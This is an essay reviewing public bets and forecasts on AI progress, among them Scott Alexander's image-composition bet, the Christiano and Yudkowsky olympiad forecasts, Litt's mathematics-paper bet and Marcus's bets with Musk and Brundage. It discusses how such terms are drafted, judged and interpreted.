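- an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
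- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one image was correct "in every particular". The essayist Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. He admitted that the robot farmer was only sort of a farmer, but passed it because the original bet hadn't asked for a robot. In the same post, he denied DALL-E 2 credit for a farmer standing in front of a cathedral instead of inside it. His grading fails the symmetry test because he was more lenient with Imagen, which won him the bet, than with DALL-E 2, which was supposed to fail.

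Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labeling company Surge AI had his staff judge the images. They accepted only the one with the cat. In the rejected images, the llama's bell looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025. The written terms worked well here because the phrase "in every particular" left him little room to argue that the images were good enough.

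Later models did better, though people still scored them differently. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post from late 2024, gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave the model's images from that December three out of five.

| Date | Model | Score out of five |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
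| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander), 4 (LessWrong post) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

Gwern agreed in 2025 that Alexander had won. The terms were easier than they look, because the model had ten tries at each prompt. A model that gets one image in five right has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten, and about a 99% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. But GPT-4o exceeded the terms by getting all five right on the first try.

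In July 2025 Alexander said the bet had been about whether AI would "master image compositionality". The terms hadn't mentioned mastery, and in 2022 he had said he did not want to claim Imagen had fully achieved it. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won but objected to this larger claim. The prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them or on similar images. When Marcus asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, it failed four times in a row.

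Marcus passes the prior-record test because he wrote in June 2022 that the real question was whether the general kind of failure persisted, not whether a model could handle particular prompts. But one of his own trials weakens the suspicion about training. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene of a scientist holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, which is about as complicated as the prompts in the bet. The model could apparently handle new scenes of that difficulty but not much harder ones.

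Alexander had found the same limit and published an example in which GPT-4o failed to draw a fox wearing lipstick, reading a newspaper and holding a basketball, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He thought the model was like a person trying to remember a long prompt after hearing it once, and expected it to improve when AI could draw one part at a time and check its work. Marcus predicted that failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models.

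In April 2026 Willison posted a picture generated by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a police car chases a pelican on a bicycle, an astronaut rides the pelican and a horse rides the astronaut. Marcus had been using a horse riding an astronaut as a test since 2022. One picture that somebody chose to share doesn't show how often the model succeeds, but it is the kind of scene Marcus had in mind.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky's olympiad forecasts

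Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky staked credibility rather than money on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and keep to its time limits. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, by Christiano, sets out their forecasts from an exchange in November 2021. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at no less than 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

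Two language models reached the gold standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given that result twice the probability Christiano had, so it should double the odds in his favor. An observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky's view a weight of

(0.50 × 0.16) / (0.50 × 0.16 + 0.50 × 0.08) = 0.08 / 0.12 = 67%

Someone who was initially 80% confident in Christiano's view should still favor it after an AI won gold, but with 67% confidence. If no AI had won gold, someone who began at 50% would have risen only to 52%, because both men had expected that outcome.

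The shift is modest because Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely. If he had said 50%, an observer who initially gave both views equal weight would have raised the weight on his to 86% after the result, but lowered it to 35% after a failure. Christiano pointed this out beforehand and invited him to name a higher number.

Even doubling the odds may be too large an update. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky won, he should get twice as much weight as Christiano. A reader objected that neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano moved his sentence to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. The two men's forecasts may also have reflected guesses about one contest more than their general views on AI.

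Christiano did say how a gold medal would change his view of AI. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" (a very sudden jump in AI's abilities) from 30% to 50%. He said that a silver or bronze would change neither, and that even gold would reveal little about the deep nature of intelligence. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, about a similar bet, asks how winning such bets can get people to change their minds. Christiano's method is a good answer because readers can hold him to numbers he wrote before he knew the result.

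The two had not agreed on the deadline. Yudkowsky had written about the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the 2025 contest. Before that contest, Christiano said on the page for Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would have given about 10% on a looser reading. With that figure, an observer who started with equal weight on each would have ended with 62% on Yudkowsky instead of 67%.

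In the same comment, Christiano set out rules for judging. The AI could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one, with no partial credit. It had four and a half hours for each day's problems, and its makers could not adjust it after seeing them or report the best of a hundred attempts. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. After the July results, according to a comment on his original post, Christiano confirmed that the AI had succeeded, and the market resolved to yes.

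Another reader admitted they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". The two forecasters had agreed on which event to forecast, but four years later the wider disagreement behind it was harder to reconstruct.

### Litt's early concession

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that AI would not be writing first-rate mathematics papers on its own by 2030. Litt would pay $750 if he lost and receive $250 if he won, so the bet favored him only if his chance of losing was below 25%.

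*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms in more detail. By March 2030, the best models would have to produce number theory papers as good as those then appearing in the *Annals of Mathematics*. The models would have to work without detailed mathematical guidance and spend at most $100,000 on computing per paper, which Litt described as a rough estimate of the cost of such a paper by a top mathematician. Litt himself would judge the result.

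In an interview with Epoch AI early in 2026, Daniel Litt still said the models were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory, his own fields. In February he publicly changed his mind. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes him as writing that he now expected to lose his bet, and that he had misjudged both the existing models and the ones to come. He thought the mood of his comments had shown this misjudgment more clearly than their content. The admission was unusually candid, because critics would have found his mood much harder to quote than a failed forecast.

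He conceded in early August 2026, shortly after OpenAI published its ten results, although no AI paper had met the terms of the bet. "It still has not happened, but I expect it will happen very soon," he said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. He had expected slower progress and thought AI would need more of the skills that human mathematicians use. Instead, he said, the models were strong enough in some areas to make up for skills they lacked.

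Litt also had an excuse not to concede. When he made the bet, he had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work in 2026 covered only "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. He could have said that this wasn't the ability he had bet against and waited until 2030, but he conceded after mentioning the difference.

Litt's concession is a good example of open revision because he stated his old view, his new one, the evidence that changed his mind and the condition that AI had not yet met. The concession was also a forecast that could turn out to be wrong. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November doesn't fully settle it, because Litt had said in a comment on Besiroglu's market that an AI proving the hypothesis autonomously should count, and Levent Alpöge guided the early part of that work. Conceding early does have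 a drawback, since nobody now has to decide whether a model has met the exact terms.

### Marcus's offer to Musk

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him a $100,000 bet on five tasks. The tasks were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do at least three in 2029.

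Others added money, and Marcus (2022), writing with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa, put the total at $500,000. Musk had not replied a week after the offer, so it remained an offer rather than a bet. His silence doesn't show that he had changed his forecast.

In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do the three tasks. He labeled this a later clarification, and it fits his original point that one or two successes would not show general intelligence. But it also made the bet he had offered two years earlier harder to win. A clarification like this is fairest when both sides agree to it, which was impossible here because nobody had taken the bet.

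Marcus would probably lose on the 2022 terms. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed tasks before 2030. They gave 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs.

### The ten tasks for the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the deadline. Marcus and Brundage dropped cooking because they did not want the bet to depend on robots.

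Marcus has promised to donate $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, whoever wins. The winner chooses the charity that receives the loser's donation, so the loser gives up only that choice. In an ordinary bet at those odds, a bettor would need to be at least 91% confident to take Brundage's side. In January 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17% chance of winning.

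The judges don't have to rule until after the deadline, so no task is officially complete. The table gives an unofficial reading of the evidence in late 2026.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Plausible, but a single invented detail could count as failure |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Plausible, but "reliably" has no agreed score |
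| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations | Open to dispute over quality and what counts as obvious |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Strong case from ARC-AGI-3, though its games are simple |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open to dispute, with no agreed number of briefs |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Models can write large programs, but reliability is in doubt |
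| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | No clear case |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No clear case |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries | Open to dispute because of the 2026 proofs |
| Convert proofs from the literature into checkable form | Strong case, but short of the agreed test |

The dispute over code is mostly about the word "reliably". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed about half the time on some software jobs that would take a person years, but that it might succeed 90% of the time only on jobs closer to hours or days. An enthusiast can therefore cite a program far longer than Marcus asked for, and a skeptic can answer that the next attempt might fail.

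AI has come closer on proofs. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI's model wrote the Lean versions of its August proofs itself. The task, however, is to convert other people's proofs.

Marcus and Brundage also made this task more precise after Litt raised concerns about it. The AI would be given 20 papers, drawn from different areas of mathematics and relying mainly on results already in formal libraries, and would have to convert them all. This is fairer than asking for "arbitrary" proofs, some of which depend on hundreds of pages of other work, but it is still demanding. A system that converts 90% of such papers would convert all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and would need a success rate of nearly 97% for an even chance.

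Brundage needs AI to complete eight of the ten tasks. If it does the seven that don't involve prize-caliber work, he still needs a book, a screenplay or a scientific discovery. His best chance is the mathematics of 2026, so the bet could depend on whether the judges decide that a single proof counts as a scientific discovery, that it shifted a paradigm and that people weren't involved enough to disqualify it. The Riemann proof is arguably more important than OpenAI's results, though some of those arguably involved less human help.

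### What the drafting left open

Marcus and Brundage gave their judges "broad discretion" but did not name them in the terms. The judges can consult anyone, take months to decide, and rule that a task is feasible even if nobody has tried it, provided it would take about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This keeps a task from being counted as a failure just because no company cared about it. But two reasonable panels could reach different results, especially on books and screenplays. The bettors could reduce that risk by choosing the judges early and having them grade some existing examples, so that everyone knows how strict they are.

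A named judge can also be inconsistent. Surge AI had marked down an orange basketball in 2022, but Gwern accepted a questionable basketball in 2025 because the whole picture had a yellow tint. This didn't change the outcome, since Alexander had four other successes. Litt had a clearer conflict of interest, because he was judging his own bet. To offset this, he said he would favor Besiroglu if the case was unclear, but a less scrupulous judge could have used the same terms to avoid ever losing.

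Some of the tasks were also proxies for abilities that interested the bettors more. Litt called his bet "an imperfect proxy" for whether the best models had become better than top mathematicians at research. Alexander's five prompts represented composition in general, but anyone could practice on them for three years. A bet on a general ability should use questions that the model's makers have not seen.

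Alexander and Vitor had also not written down what a win would mean. Alexander took the win as support for his view that understanding consists of matching deeper and deeper patterns, while Marcus saw only success on five prompts. Marcus and Brundage did better by agreeing that completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they did not say what seven would mean. One reader pointed out that few people can write a Pulitzer-caliber book or make a Nobel-caliber discovery. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if an AI were as general as an ordinary adult.

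A forecast can also be so strong that betting against it is almost risk-free. After Musk made a bolder claim in 2024, Marcus and a partner offered him another bet. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus explains that they could have won by finding a single piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. He said that he would not have taken the bet in Musk's place either. A win on those terms would have refuted Musk's literal claim but shown little about how capable AI was.

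### Whether precise terms measure the wrong thing

The usual objection to such bets is that people choose terms they can settle, which may not capture what they disagree about. Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) acknowledge this problem in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. They found it hard to define a crash, so they chose the revenue of three prominent companies, partly because the figures are public. One of those companies could lose revenue through fraud or an internal crisis while the rest of the market did well.

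A good record on easily settled questions may not carry over to other questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how much worse they do on less traditional ones. Similarly, people who win bets with clear terms may be less reliable when they interpret the results.

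One bet should change a person's mind only a little, but that doesn't justify preferring vague claims. Christiano and Yudkowsky's forecasts moved an observer who had thought each equally likely to be right from 50% to 67%, and several independent questions like theirs could move the observer much further. If nobody says what "real understanding" would allow a model to do, no result can change anyone's mind about it by a definite amount.

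Better terms can also make a bet test more of what the two sides disagree about. Marcus and Alexander could ask a third person to write 100 new image prompts after a model's release, each describing five objects and how they relate to each other. They could check that ordinary people understand the prompts and agree beforehand that 90 correct pictures on the first try would count as success. This test would still not cover everything people mean by composition, but a model could no longer pass just by being trained on a few famous prompts.

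Some judgments will always be hard to reduce to a score. Litt told Epoch AI that the best way to judge a mathematical problem's difficulty may be to look at the structure of the proof afterward. But he warned that this leads to goalpost-moving when the proof comes from AI, because people then say, "Well, that wasn't that hard. I just pressed a button." Mathematicians who rate a problem beforehand may misjudge its difficulty, but their rating can't be lowered by the knowledge that an AI solved it.
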